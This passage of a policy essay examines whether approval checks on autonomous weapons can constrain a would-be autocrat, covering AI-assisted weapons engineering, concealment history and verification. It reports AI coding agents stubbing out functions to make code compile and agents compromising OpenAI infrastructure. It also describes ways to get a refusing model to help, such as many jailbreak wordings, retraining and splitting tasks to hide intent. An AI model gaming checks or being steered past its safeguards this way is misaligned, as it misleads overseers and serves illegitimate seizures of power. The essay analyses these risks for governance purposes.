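The 30-day rule on grants makes the veto weaker than an approval check on a weapon, because a grant goes ahead if the committee doesn't object in time. A government that could delay the committee's meetings could get a grant through without winning a vote. Requiring the committee's approval would fix this problem, but it would also let the committee block research by doing nothing.

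The proposal would probably not bind a state determined to build an unchecked force, but it could slow the work and make it more visible. Universities train many of the people who could write targeting software, and staff would be better protected if their university refused the work than if they resigned individually. The risk memos and public records of decisions could also warn opponents early, at least about projects that needed a university's help.

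## AI systems as weapons engineers

A ruler who cannot find enough willing engineers might use AI systems instead. Forethought argues that once AI can automate cognitive and physical labour, it could design and manufacture powerful weapons "without any human involvement", which would leave nobody to refuse, stall or reveal the work. In its example, a company has replaced all its staff with AI and owns vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government moves against its monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones, which neutralise senior officials and patrol the capital.

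Forethought's example depends on AI systems that do not exist yet, which would surpass the best human experts at weapons development and control robots that replace manual labourers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies around the clock, if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. One project could then put more thought into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

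A ruler who only wants to leave out an approval check can keep some human staff, as long as they are few enough for him to choose people he trusts. He can also copy the weapon his state already has instead of inventing a better one. How much AI helps him depends on how many people and how much time he still needs to write the software and to design, test, manufacture and deploy the weapon.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

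The best evidence that AI can do a software team's work comes from Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

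Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making Claude look good. But the translated program is in use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet been fully released.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide based on the discussion. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others checked it for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. The first full draft did not work at all, and at one stage the copies had about 16,000 compiler errors to divide among themselves.

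Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, some copies undid each other's work. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the reviewing copies, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

A ruler who wants to leave out an approval check would start from a similar position if his state holds the code for its existing weapons. His engineers would have a working program to copy and tests that show how it should behave. Removing one component is usually a much smaller job than translating half a million lines. If a supplier holds the code, AI could help the engineers write a substitute, though they would have less to copy.

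AI also makes refusal by staff less effective. Suppose a ruler needs ten engineers and can find only six. If AI cut the team to two, he would have more than enough. But Sumner recognised bad output because he had worked on Bun for five years and knew the program well. A ruler would need someone who knew the weapon's software equally well, and there might be only a few such people.

Bun was also unusually easy for AI to translate because its test suite made more than a million automatic checks, so the copies of Claude could find out at once whether the new version behaved like the old one. Nobody has a test suite like that for software that distinguishes a president's supporters from his opponents on a city street.

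### How much AI can do alone

The AI evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length defined by how long the task takes people. The horizon doubled about every four months in the original data, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in November, as they report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

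Companies' records of their own work give much shorter times. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, has an 80 per cent horizon of four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares this with tasks that staff gave to AI at Google and OpenAI. At the same success rate, AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for vague requests and faulty tools.

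The gap has good explanations. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, whereas a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. A weapons project would probably resemble work inside a company more than a benchmark, since its engineers would be specialists and their instructions would often be vague.

A steady doubling in the length of tasks that AI handles can also be misleading. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolates from early progress could easily expect AI to handle a project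 of several months sooner than it will.

AI agents at OpenAI still need a lot of human help with longer tasks, but less than they did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that humans had intervened at least once in over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours. A November update with the same title estimated that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. For tasks of two to four hours, it rose from 23 to 46 per cent.

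Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25 per cent when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people have to correct. A ruler with no experts left might not notice such mistakes.

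Anthropic gives an idea of how much AI can speed up a whole organisation. METR spent 11 weeks there and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but called this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, some staff guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

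Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, AI only roughly doubled the pace of a company that has some of the best models in the world and does work that suits them. A weapons maker that also has to build and test physical machines would probably gain less from the same AI.

### Why faster coding does not mean faster weapons

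Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, including agents that work unattended, developers saved changes to their code 180 per cent more often and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more finished versions of their software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total app use did not.

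The economists explain the drop by treating software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort. People still have to review the code and decide what to release. The economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. This is low, so extra AI output adds little without more human effort.

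A single stage shows how strong the effect is. Let *A* be the work AI sends to the stage and *H* the human effort there, with both equal to 1 at first. If the two have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and further increases add at most a fraction of a per cent. To get much more out of the stage, the ruler has to add human effort, which in a weapons programme means more of the inspectors, test staff and operators he was trying to do without.

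But the 30 per cent figure probably understates what AI could do for a determined ruler. It measures how many releases ordinary developers make, whereas a ruler needs only one and can put all his trusted people on it. Sumner finished quickly partly because he worked on a single project, had nobody to persuade, and could merge the new version when he was satisfied. A ruler can also skip some of the review if he will accept a less reliable weapon.

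Demirer and colleagues point out that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, and warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI's and METR's figures also come from computer work, so they are very weak evidence of how quickly AI could get new hardware, such as an airframe or engine, to work.

### Design and testing

AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models on millions of attempts and reward the successful ones. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that such training is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm. In one of METR's new tests, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

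Only some weapons design tasks can be checked reliably in simulation. A simulation can show whether a wing produces enough lift or a battery will last the flight, and AI could try thousands of variations. Nobody has a simulation that reliably shows whether 500 drones could keep a legislature closed for a week. A ruler who relied on AI for that judgement would find out whether it was right only when he launched the coup.

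Design is a minor obstacle for small drones, because the ruler can buy a finished airframe or copy one. Better AI might speed up the design of jet engines, which delayed the embargoed states, but the ruler would still have to build engines and run them until they broke.

Testing takes time even for software. Bun's translation passed its whole test suite on all six types of computer that Sumner checked, but still introduced 19 known faults. In one, a placeholder value cut the number of file names the program could remember from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded the new limit. In another, the translated code skipped an important step in the version for users, because the Rust command that replaced the original runs only in the version for developers.

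Bun's developers fixed these faults after users had tried the new version. A ruler who keeps his weapons for a coup has no users to find their faults. He could hold exercises, but drones that behave well on an empty range may not do so in a city with jammers, crowds and tall buildings. AI can plan the flights and analyse the results, and more drones allow more tests at once, but each flight takes as long as before.

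The skipped step in Bun also suggests that a state could lose an approval check by accident. If a programmer had put the check inside that kind of command, a weapon running the translated software would have required approval in every developer test but fired without it in the field. A state that uses AI to rewrite weapon software therefore has to test the exact version it issues to its forces.

### Manufacture and service

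Forethought agrees that building a significant force today takes many people a long time. It argues that manufacture could be automated, mainly because it expects humanoid robots to become cheaper and an enormous amount of AI labour could improve them. Even without robots, AI can already help a factory by writing control software, comparing suppliers or finding the cause of a defect. But AI cannot speed up the delivery of a motor from China, and someone still has to repair the machines.

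A ruler whose factories already make drones may gain little from replacing the factory workers with AI. People who fit motors and batteries usually don't know whether the software will require approval, so they have no particular reason to refuse. The staff most likely to object are those who write the software, run the tests and command the units. AI can already do much of the coding, but it is a long way from replacing the testers and commanders.

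In Forethought's scenario, the chief executive can build an army quickly because the company already has robots and factories. Manufacture could take weeks in an economy like that. A ruler would then depend on whichever company or agency controls the robots, and it could block him in a way that no one can today. If he controlled the robots himself, almost nothing in the manufacturing stage would slow him down.

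After weapons leave the factory, someone also has to store them, fit the explosives, charge the batteries, move them into position and replace the ones that fail. Pilots or targeting software then have to direct them. A small team could do all this for a few hundred drones, and a ruler could do without the team only if robots could handle unfamiliar buildings and damaged equipment. An army of thousands of machines would need a far larger team, unless other machines did the work.

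### An AI system that refuses

An AI system that does the engineering could refuse to leave out the approval check, and the ruler would then need to persuade, replace or retrain it. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to include these rules in their model specs, the documents that describe how their AI should behave.

In some ways a model would be a better objector than a person. The ruler cannot threaten its family or offer it a promotion. He also cannot search for a willing copy the way he could search for willing people among 3,000 engineers, because all copies of a model have the same training.

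But if the ruler finds a way to get one copy of a model to help, it will probably work on the others. Suppose each wording of a forbidden request has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. If the ruler's staff try 100 wordings, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent, and they can then reuse it. These numbers are invented, but Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that it was fundamentally difficult to make AI resist people who deliberately try to get around its rules.

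An AI model that followed a rule to obey the law would leave out the approval check on request unless the law required it. If the law did require it, the model could help enforce the requirement by objecting while the weapon was being designed, before it was delivered. That is a good reason to put the requirement in a statute, even if a ruler would be willing to break it.

The ruler could still claim a legal exception by producing a secret legal opinion, declaring an emergency, or saying that the version without the check was only for testing. A model that sees a few files and a short instruction often can't tell whether the claim is true. Forethought asks how much legal risk an AI system should take, and what it should do when authorities disagree about the law. In one of its scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which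 comes first, and the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

A ruler could also hide a project's purpose by dividing the work among copies of an AI. In Sumner's project, the reviewing copies of Claude saw only the changed code and none of the reasoning behind it. Dividing a secret project among people tends to slow it down, but AI coding projects already divide work because it is efficient. The ruler could ask one copy to write a general function that skips a step when a setting is off and another to turn the setting off, and neither request would look like part of a coup.

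Forethought says AI companies should keep logs and review them, together with what they know about each user's job, for patterns across many sessions. This could expose a plan that no single request reveals. But the reviewer must have access to the logs, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If the ruler's own ministry keeps the logs, he can choose who reads them.

Stricter refusals would also get in the way of honest work, since testers and commanders sometimes need a version of a weapon without the approval check. But a model that accepted every explanation for leaving out the check would do nothing to stop the ruler.

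A refusal by one company's model would probably not stop the work for long. When OpenAI restricted the use of its most capable class of models, Astra, in August, the computing power it gave to those models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models made up about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures measure computing power, not finished work, but they suggest that researchers can switch models quickly. A ruler could also use a freely downloadable model, which anyone with enough technical skill can retrain to stop refusing.

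AI might disobey the ruler for reasons unrelated to the law. OpenAI shut down part of its training system for a time in July after finding that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Forethought warns that someone who stages a coup with AI that only pretends to share his aims might win and then lose power to the AI. A ruler who had replaced all his engineers with AI would have nobody to tell him whether his weapons would obey him. A careful ruler would keep a few human experts to check, and any of them could refuse to help or could expose the project.

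### How much of the build time AI can remove

If software takes a share *p* of a project's build time and AI makes that part *k* times faster, the new build time is

(1 − *p* + *p*/*k*) × the old build time.

Sumner expected Bun's translation to take a year, but it took 11 days, so *k* was about 33. The table uses that figure, which is generous because few weapons have tests as thorough as Bun's. The shares in the first column are guesses, and the calculation assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends.

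| Project | Software's share of the build time | New build time, as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the check out of an existing weapon | 90% | 13% |
| Build a new type of small drone | 33% | 68% |
| Build a new combat aircraft | 10% | 90% |

With AI, a year-long project to leave the check out of an existing weapon would take between six and seven weeks. An eight-year aircraft project, as long as Israel took to field the Kfir, would still take more than seven years, because even instant software work would shorten it by only a tenth. AI therefore saves the most time on the weapons that were already the quickest to replace.

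The calculation would change if AI also sped up the other stages. Robots that could run a factory would speed up manufacturing, and better simulations would replace some test flights. If manufacturing and testing became ten times faster along with everything else, the aircraft would take less than ten months. Forethought expects something like this once AI can do physical as well as cognitive work, but the evidence from 2026 comes almost entirely from work that people do on computers.

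Software that picks out the ruler's opponents in a crowd is the hardest case to predict. AI might develop it quickly because it is a software problem, and the ruler could then copy it onto any number of drones. But the engineers would still need data from the city where he planned to use it and a reliable way to test it. If AI solved this problem, the ruler could do without his pilots, the last large group of people who could ground a force of small drones by refusing to fly them.

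## Whether a weapons programme without the check can be hidden

If AI lets a ruler build weapons with a smaller team, fewer people can give the project away. His opponents need to learn both that he is building weapons and that the weapons lack the approval check. Building leaves traces such as factories, orders for parts and test flights, but the missing check leaves almost none, because a drone that needs three people's consent looks the same as one that needs nobody's.

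An approval check in software would be as hard to see as autonomy is, which is already a problem for researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons. The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and only the control software differs. Even if an army let inspectors read that software, it could load another version after they left. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that autonomy may be one setting on a remotely operated weapon.

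A ruler can therefore announce a drone programme, justify it by a foreign threat and hide only that the drones lack the approval check.

South Africa did something similar with uranium. In July 1970 its prime minister told parliament that the country had its own enrichment process and stressed its peaceful uses, according to Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, the government announced the project because too many people already knew of it, and kept only its purpose secret. Stumpf maintains that the government did not officially want a deterrent until about 1977. Either way, the plant also made reactor fuel, so the public explanation was partly true.

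Outsiders could not see who controlled South Africa's nuclear bombs. The country built each bomb in two halves, which could leave the vault together only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code. A satellite photograph of the building would not have shown whether the code was split among them or held by one man.

### Five programmes that governments hid

The best historical evidence about concealment comes from much larger projects.

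| Programme | Work began | Size | Public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | 1939 | About 75,000 workers at Oak Ridge alone | August 1945 | The US government, after using the bomb |
| South African nuclear weapons | 1971 | 100 staff at the bomb factory in the early 1980s, 300 by 1989 | Test site in August 1977, arsenal in March 1993 | Soviet and American intelligence, then President de Klerk |
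| Iraqi uranium enrichment by electromagnets | 1982 | About 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers in the whole nuclear programme | Mid-1991 | A defector and UN inspectors |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | By about the end of 2001 | Two very large excavations | August 2002 | An exile group |
| American F-117 stealth aircraft | 1978 | 59 aircraft ordered | Rumours from the 1980s, official confirmation in November 1988 | The US Air Force |

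Some of these dates are approximate. The South African programme could also be dated from 1974, when the prime minister approved building an explosive and a test site. The list leaves out undiscovered programmes, so it probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are.

*AI Verification (2021)* quotes Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defense, who wanted to detect a violation "in time to respond effectively" and deny the violator the benefit of the violation. This is close to requiring that D + R < B, meaning that detection and response together take less time than building.

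Outsiders found three of these programmes before the weapons were ready. South Africa first put enriched uranium in a bomb in November 1979, two years after outsiders discovered its test site. When outsiders found the other two programmes, Iraq was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one bomb, and Iran was still building its enrichment plant at Natanz. But the F-117 had been in service for five years when the Air Force acknowledged it.

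Discovery did not always stop the work. After Western governments protested in 1977, South Africa sealed its test shafts and went on to complete six bombs. Iraq revealed its secret work only after losing a war. Detection took years in most of these cases, and opponents who were equally slow would discover a small drone force long after it was ready.

### What legislators and auditors caught

American officials first paid for the atomic bomb with money from other Army accounts. In 1944 they needed $800 million and asked congressional leaders to hide it in a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, found that only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. She found no sign in the records of the floor debates that anyone questioned the item.

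Two legislators noticed signs of the Manhattan Project. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste, asked about the unexplained spending, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Representative Albert Engel, who paid for his own trips to look for waste at military sites, became suspicious when the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge. The War Department's Robert Patterson (1945) wrote in a memo that he had persuaded Engel to give up a visit, at least for the time being. Engel and a few colleagues got in during 1945.

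Both men came close to discovering the secret without knowing what it was, and both stopped looking into it when a senior official asked them to. That was reasonable in a war most of Congress supported. A ruler who could point to a foreign threat could make the same request.

Congress knew more about the F-117. In its own announcement, reproduced in Luftfahrt-History's *F-117 Nighthawk Stealth Fighter*, the Air Force claimed that the programme had had support from both parties since the start. When news of stealth aircraft leaked in 1980, a House subcommittee held hearings on the leak and published *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981). Legislators who know a secret can thus help to keep it. A ruler might brief a few friendly committee members on his drones, which would make later objections from other members look uninformed.

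Auditors were better at finding missing paperwork than hidden weapons. *Special Access Programs*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined Pentagon programmes with tighter secrecy than ordinary classified work. It found that the department could not say how many it had and kept no full list, citing security. Another House subcommittee learned in 1986 that Lockheed, which built the F-117, had lost track of secret documents and prepared "improper" audit forms to account for them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). GAO also blamed the Pentagon's weak supervision of the company. By December 1992, oversight had increased after years of complaints from Congress, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992).

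An auditor would be unlikely to notice a small drone purchase from its cost. Even at American prices, 2,000 drones would cost only about 1 per cent as much as the Pentagon's current programme for buying small drones. But if someone had to sign a certificate for the approval check before the state paid for each weapon, auditors might notice when one was missing.

### What foreign intelligence services caught

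Foreign intelligence services had more success, especially with large construction work. A Soviet satellite found South Africa's test site in the Kalahari Desert on 30 July 1977, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, which quickly confirmed the finding. American intelligence used satellite images and records of Iranian purchases to investigate Natanz. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) cites a December 2002 report that the Americans had suspected the site for about a year.

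Iraq got much further. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two members of the inspection teams, estimates that the country spent $5 billion to $10 billion on nuclear weapons between 1981 and 1991. Iraq developed its electromagnetic separators, which use magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight, partly at a research centre that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already inspecting. The agency's inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The agency could have demanded a special inspection but never did, and no government asked for one.

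The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that analysts had also ruled out electromagnetic separation, which they thought was too slow and inefficient for anyone to use after the 1940s. Iraq needed no controlled parts for this method, and it ordered iron cores from Europe in a rough form that would not raise suspicion, then finished them at home. During the 1991 war an American plane happened to fire a few rockets at a large building at Tarmiya. Hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment, so the Americans learned that the building mattered, but not what it was for. An engineer who fled during the first UN inspection explained its purpose, and in June inspectors photographed about 100 lorries carrying the separators away.

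In several cases outsiders found a site but misjudged its purpose. American analysts took Tarmiya for a possible centrifuge or missile plant. The exiles who exposed Natanz called it a fuel factory, and an independent analyst, Corey Hinderstein, publicly identified it as a centrifuge plant only in December. Foreign governments thought South Africa was about to explode a bomb, but South African officials later said they had planned only a rehearsal without enriched uranium. Analysts made these mistakes even though nuclear sites look different from ordinary factories. They would have much more trouble telling from outside whether a drone had an approval check.

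### Which signs a drone programme would give

Building a few thousand small drones would leave far fewer visible signs than any of the five programmes did. The builder needs no desert shafts or power station, and a factory that already makes drones needs no new building. Its purchases of motors and batteries would look like any other drone maker's, and in an industry as large as Ukraine's, an order for 2,000 drones would hardly stand out.

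Tests gave away the Kalahari site, and crashes helped to expose the F-117. Two F-117 pilots died in crashes, in July 1986 and October 1987, while the aircraft was still officially secret. Drone crashes are common and kill no pilots, and test flights on a military range would attract little attention. Drones that choose their own targets would need more testing. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials that would be hard to hide. A ruler with sixty loyal pilots could avoid those trials by having the pilots control the drones.

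South Africa's bomb factory is the closest comparison in size. In the early 1980s only about 40 of its 100 staff worked directly on the weapons, and its annual budget was about $3 million. The turning to the factory was marked "Workshop", and managers refused to put advanced communications equipment on the roof because it might attract spies. The factory stood inside a larger site where the state arms company tested vehicles, which gave people a reason to come and go. The larger enrichment plant was publicly known. A ruler could likewise put a small team inside a well-known drone industry.

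Secrecy can also attract attention. Engel became suspicious because the Army turned him away. When South Africa moved uranium at night to dismantle its bombs, the military guards along the road made local people curious, and one of them demanded an explanation. The state stopped posting guards, and later shipments drew less interest. This is another reason for a ruler to build openly and hide only the missing check.

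Staff could still reveal it, as the Iraqi engineer did. Workers may also expose a project without meaning to. People at Lockheed's plant sued over chemicals they said had made them ill, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the litigation had revealed some details of the secret programme.

The approvers may be the best placed to notice a missing check. If a new drone unit trains for months without asking for their consent, they could ask why, provided they know the unit exists. An independent supplier of approval modules could also notice if, for example, the army bought 5,000 drones but only 3,000 modules. Both would need access to the army's figures, and the ruler could explain a temporary shortage of modules more easily than a permanent one.

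### Inspecting records instead of weapons

Gubrud and Altmann concluded in 2013 that inspectors could not realistically prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They proposed that inspectors check afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. Their scheme, which Altmann updated in 2024, works like this:

1. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The state keeps this record.
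2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing any part of the record would change the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. A sealed "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. It sends both to another glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes. Months later they choose some attacks, ask for the full records and calculate the hashes again. If the hashes match, the state has not altered the records.

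The command must come before the shot, and the console's code on the weapon shows that they were in contact. A state would not have to reveal its tactics during a war. Altmann thinks the extra equipment would cost very little, since armies already record remote attacks, but he says researchers still need to study ways of cheating and develop special rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they hit.

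To cover approval checks, the scheme would also have to record a signed consent from each approver. Otherwise, a ruler who flew drones through loyal pilots could pass Gubrud and Altmann's test, because a human would have ordered each attack. With the consents on record, a judge could see whether an approver had consented to an attack that the army said she had approved.

Even then, the evidence would come after the attack. If the ruler used his drones to close the legislature, he would control the state that was supposed to hand over the records. Inspecting records of training flights could give earlier warning, though he could train with the check switched on.

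A ruler could leave out the glass box as well as the check. Gubrud and Altmann want states to register every remotely operated weapon, and they rely on intelligence services to find any that go unregistered. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they expect these services to detect any activity "large enough in scale and scope" to be a significant strategic threat. But a few hundred drones could be enough for a coup without threatening any foreign country, so these services might never look for them.

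Kallenborn would look for physical evidence of autonomy after an attack. A reaction too quick for a person suggests that a computer chose the target, and so does a swarm of hundreds of drones that adapts as it flies. Investigators can also take apart crashed drones. A drone that could not receive commands probably acted alone, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. He warns that military drones may use encryption or destroy themselves to prevent such inspection. The method is also weaker at showing whether a drone skipped approval, because one with no receiver might have obtained every consent before take-off.

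Inspectors could test whether weapons fire without approval. Suppose an army has 2,000 drones and 200 of them lack the check. If inspectors choose 20 at random and try to fire each one on a range without approval, they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that lacks the check. But this works only if the drones without the check are among the 2,000 open to inspection, and the ruler could remove the check from other drones afterwards. Weapons with a secret loyalty might also pass the test, since researchers have already demonstrated AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them, according to Forethought.

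Governments trying to detect the misuse of AI have emphasised hardware because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Monitoring hardware helps with the largest AI systems, which need enormous numbers of chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), however, small systems may often be enough for narrow military uses, and methods based on people, such as whistleblower programmes, apply much more widely.

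The record of arms control is mixed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used inspection system for each of three types of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems did. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Biological Weapons Convention had no formal inspections, and that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed it. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. It argues in a related article that verification works best when agreements give inspectors deep access and settle in advance what triggers an inspection.

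These treaties bind states to one another. A domestic approval check would need inspectors who could enter the ruler's own factories and report to people he does not control.

### Why a foreign service may keep quiet

Foreign spies sometimes know more about a secret weapons programme than the country's own legislature does. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's description of the atomic bomb while most of Congress did not know the project existed. American security officers had opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to Aftergood (2014), yet an official history written in 1944 wrongly concluded that foreign espionage had failed. The Soviets wanted to copy the bomb, so they had no reason to tell Congress about it.

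An intelligence service that wants to stop a programme may still not take its evidence to the opposition. Moscow supported the African National Congress (ANC), the movement fighting the South African government, but in 1977 it took its evidence about the Kalahari site to Washington. Washington and its allies had more influence over the South African government. France, for instance, hinted that it might cancel the sale of two power reactors. The site became public within weeks because American officials talked to the press. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviets, later claimed that the two superpowers had already discussed the programme privately in 1976.

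Confidentiality rules can also help keep a weapons programme hidden from the public. When IAEA inspectors began work in South Africa in 1991, they found a large stock of weapon-grade uranium and suspected a past bomb programme. Their rules did not allow them to tell the public, and the government insisted on strict secrecy. The ANC learned about the stock from press leaks and spent months demanding answers. De Klerk admitted the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, more than three years after it had ended.

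Natanz became public in a less orderly way. Lewis reports that the United States briefed the IAEA in mid-2002, a few weeks before the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference about the site in Washington on 14 August. The group's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) claims that the sites had been secret until then. In an earlier post, *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Lewis argues that someone had leaked the American information to the exiles. If so, the public found out either because an official broke the rules or because a government used the exiles to publish what it preferred not to announce.

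A foreign government that discovered an unchecked drone force would have further reasons to stay silent. It might lose an informant by revealing what it knew, or it might prefer the ruler to his opponents. It could also threaten to expose him unless he granted it a trade deal or a military base. If its hackers had found a way into the drones, publishing the discovery might prompt him to fix the weakness.

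Opponents who received the information might struggle to use it. A court or legislature would want evidence, but an intelligence service protecting its sources might offer only a claim. The ruler could then accuse his opponents of working for a foreign power. It would also be much harder to prove to the public that a piece of software is missing than to show them a photograph of two enormous holes in the ground.

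## Whether a delay of months or years is enough for opponents to act

An approval check protects against a ruler who builds new weapons without it only if his opponents can detect the project and stop it before the weapons are ready. Nuclear policy has long used almost the same test, and experts in the field have argued at length about how much delay is enough.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough uranium or plutonium for one nuclear bomb. Analysts usually assume one bomb takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). In 2013 Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The 2015 nuclear agreement raised it to about 12 months by restricting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions.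 According to Heinonen and Henderson, officials in Washington reasoned that a full year would leave enough time to detect a violation.

The nuclear analyst Eric Brewer, in a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted by the blog Ozardiplo (2022), described nuclear breakout as three clocks, for producing the material, detecting the work and responding to it. For autonomous weapons, these correspond to the ruler's build time and his opponents' detection and response times. Brewer wrote that production used to take long enough for others to detect the work and respond, but no longer did. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to breach its limits in 2019. By June 2022 Iran's breakout time was under ten days, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal*.

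Breakout time is shorter than build time because it covers only producing enough uranium for a bomb. Iran would have needed another one to two years to turn that uranium into a weapon. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated that Iran was six months from having the uranium and about two years from having a bomb. Likewise, a ruler's build time lasts until he has a usable number of drones without approval checks, not just the first one.

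But the last steps may also be the easiest to hide. The Arms Control Association's *The Nonproliferation Consequences of Biden's Inaction on the Iran Nuclear Deal* warned that the work would be much harder to detect once Iran had moved the uranium to secret sites. A state can also do much of the work before it breaks any rule. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. If approval checks are only software, a state that owns thousands of drones with them has already done most of the work of building drones without them.

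### What critics thought a year was worth

Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* reprints a 2015 op-ed by Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, and Ray Takeyh, an Iran specialist. They traced what would happen after the United States noticed a violation:

1. American intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories would check the evidence, which could take months.
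2. The IAEA would negotiate with Iran for access to the site, which could also take months.
3. The UN Security Council would argue about the response for at least a few more months.
4. Any new sanctions would then need time to hurt Iran's economy.

If the first three stages took three months each, nine months of the year would pass before anyone imposed a sanction. The op-ed acknowledges that the United States could use force without waiting for the UN, but says it had never done so over a broken arms control agreement.

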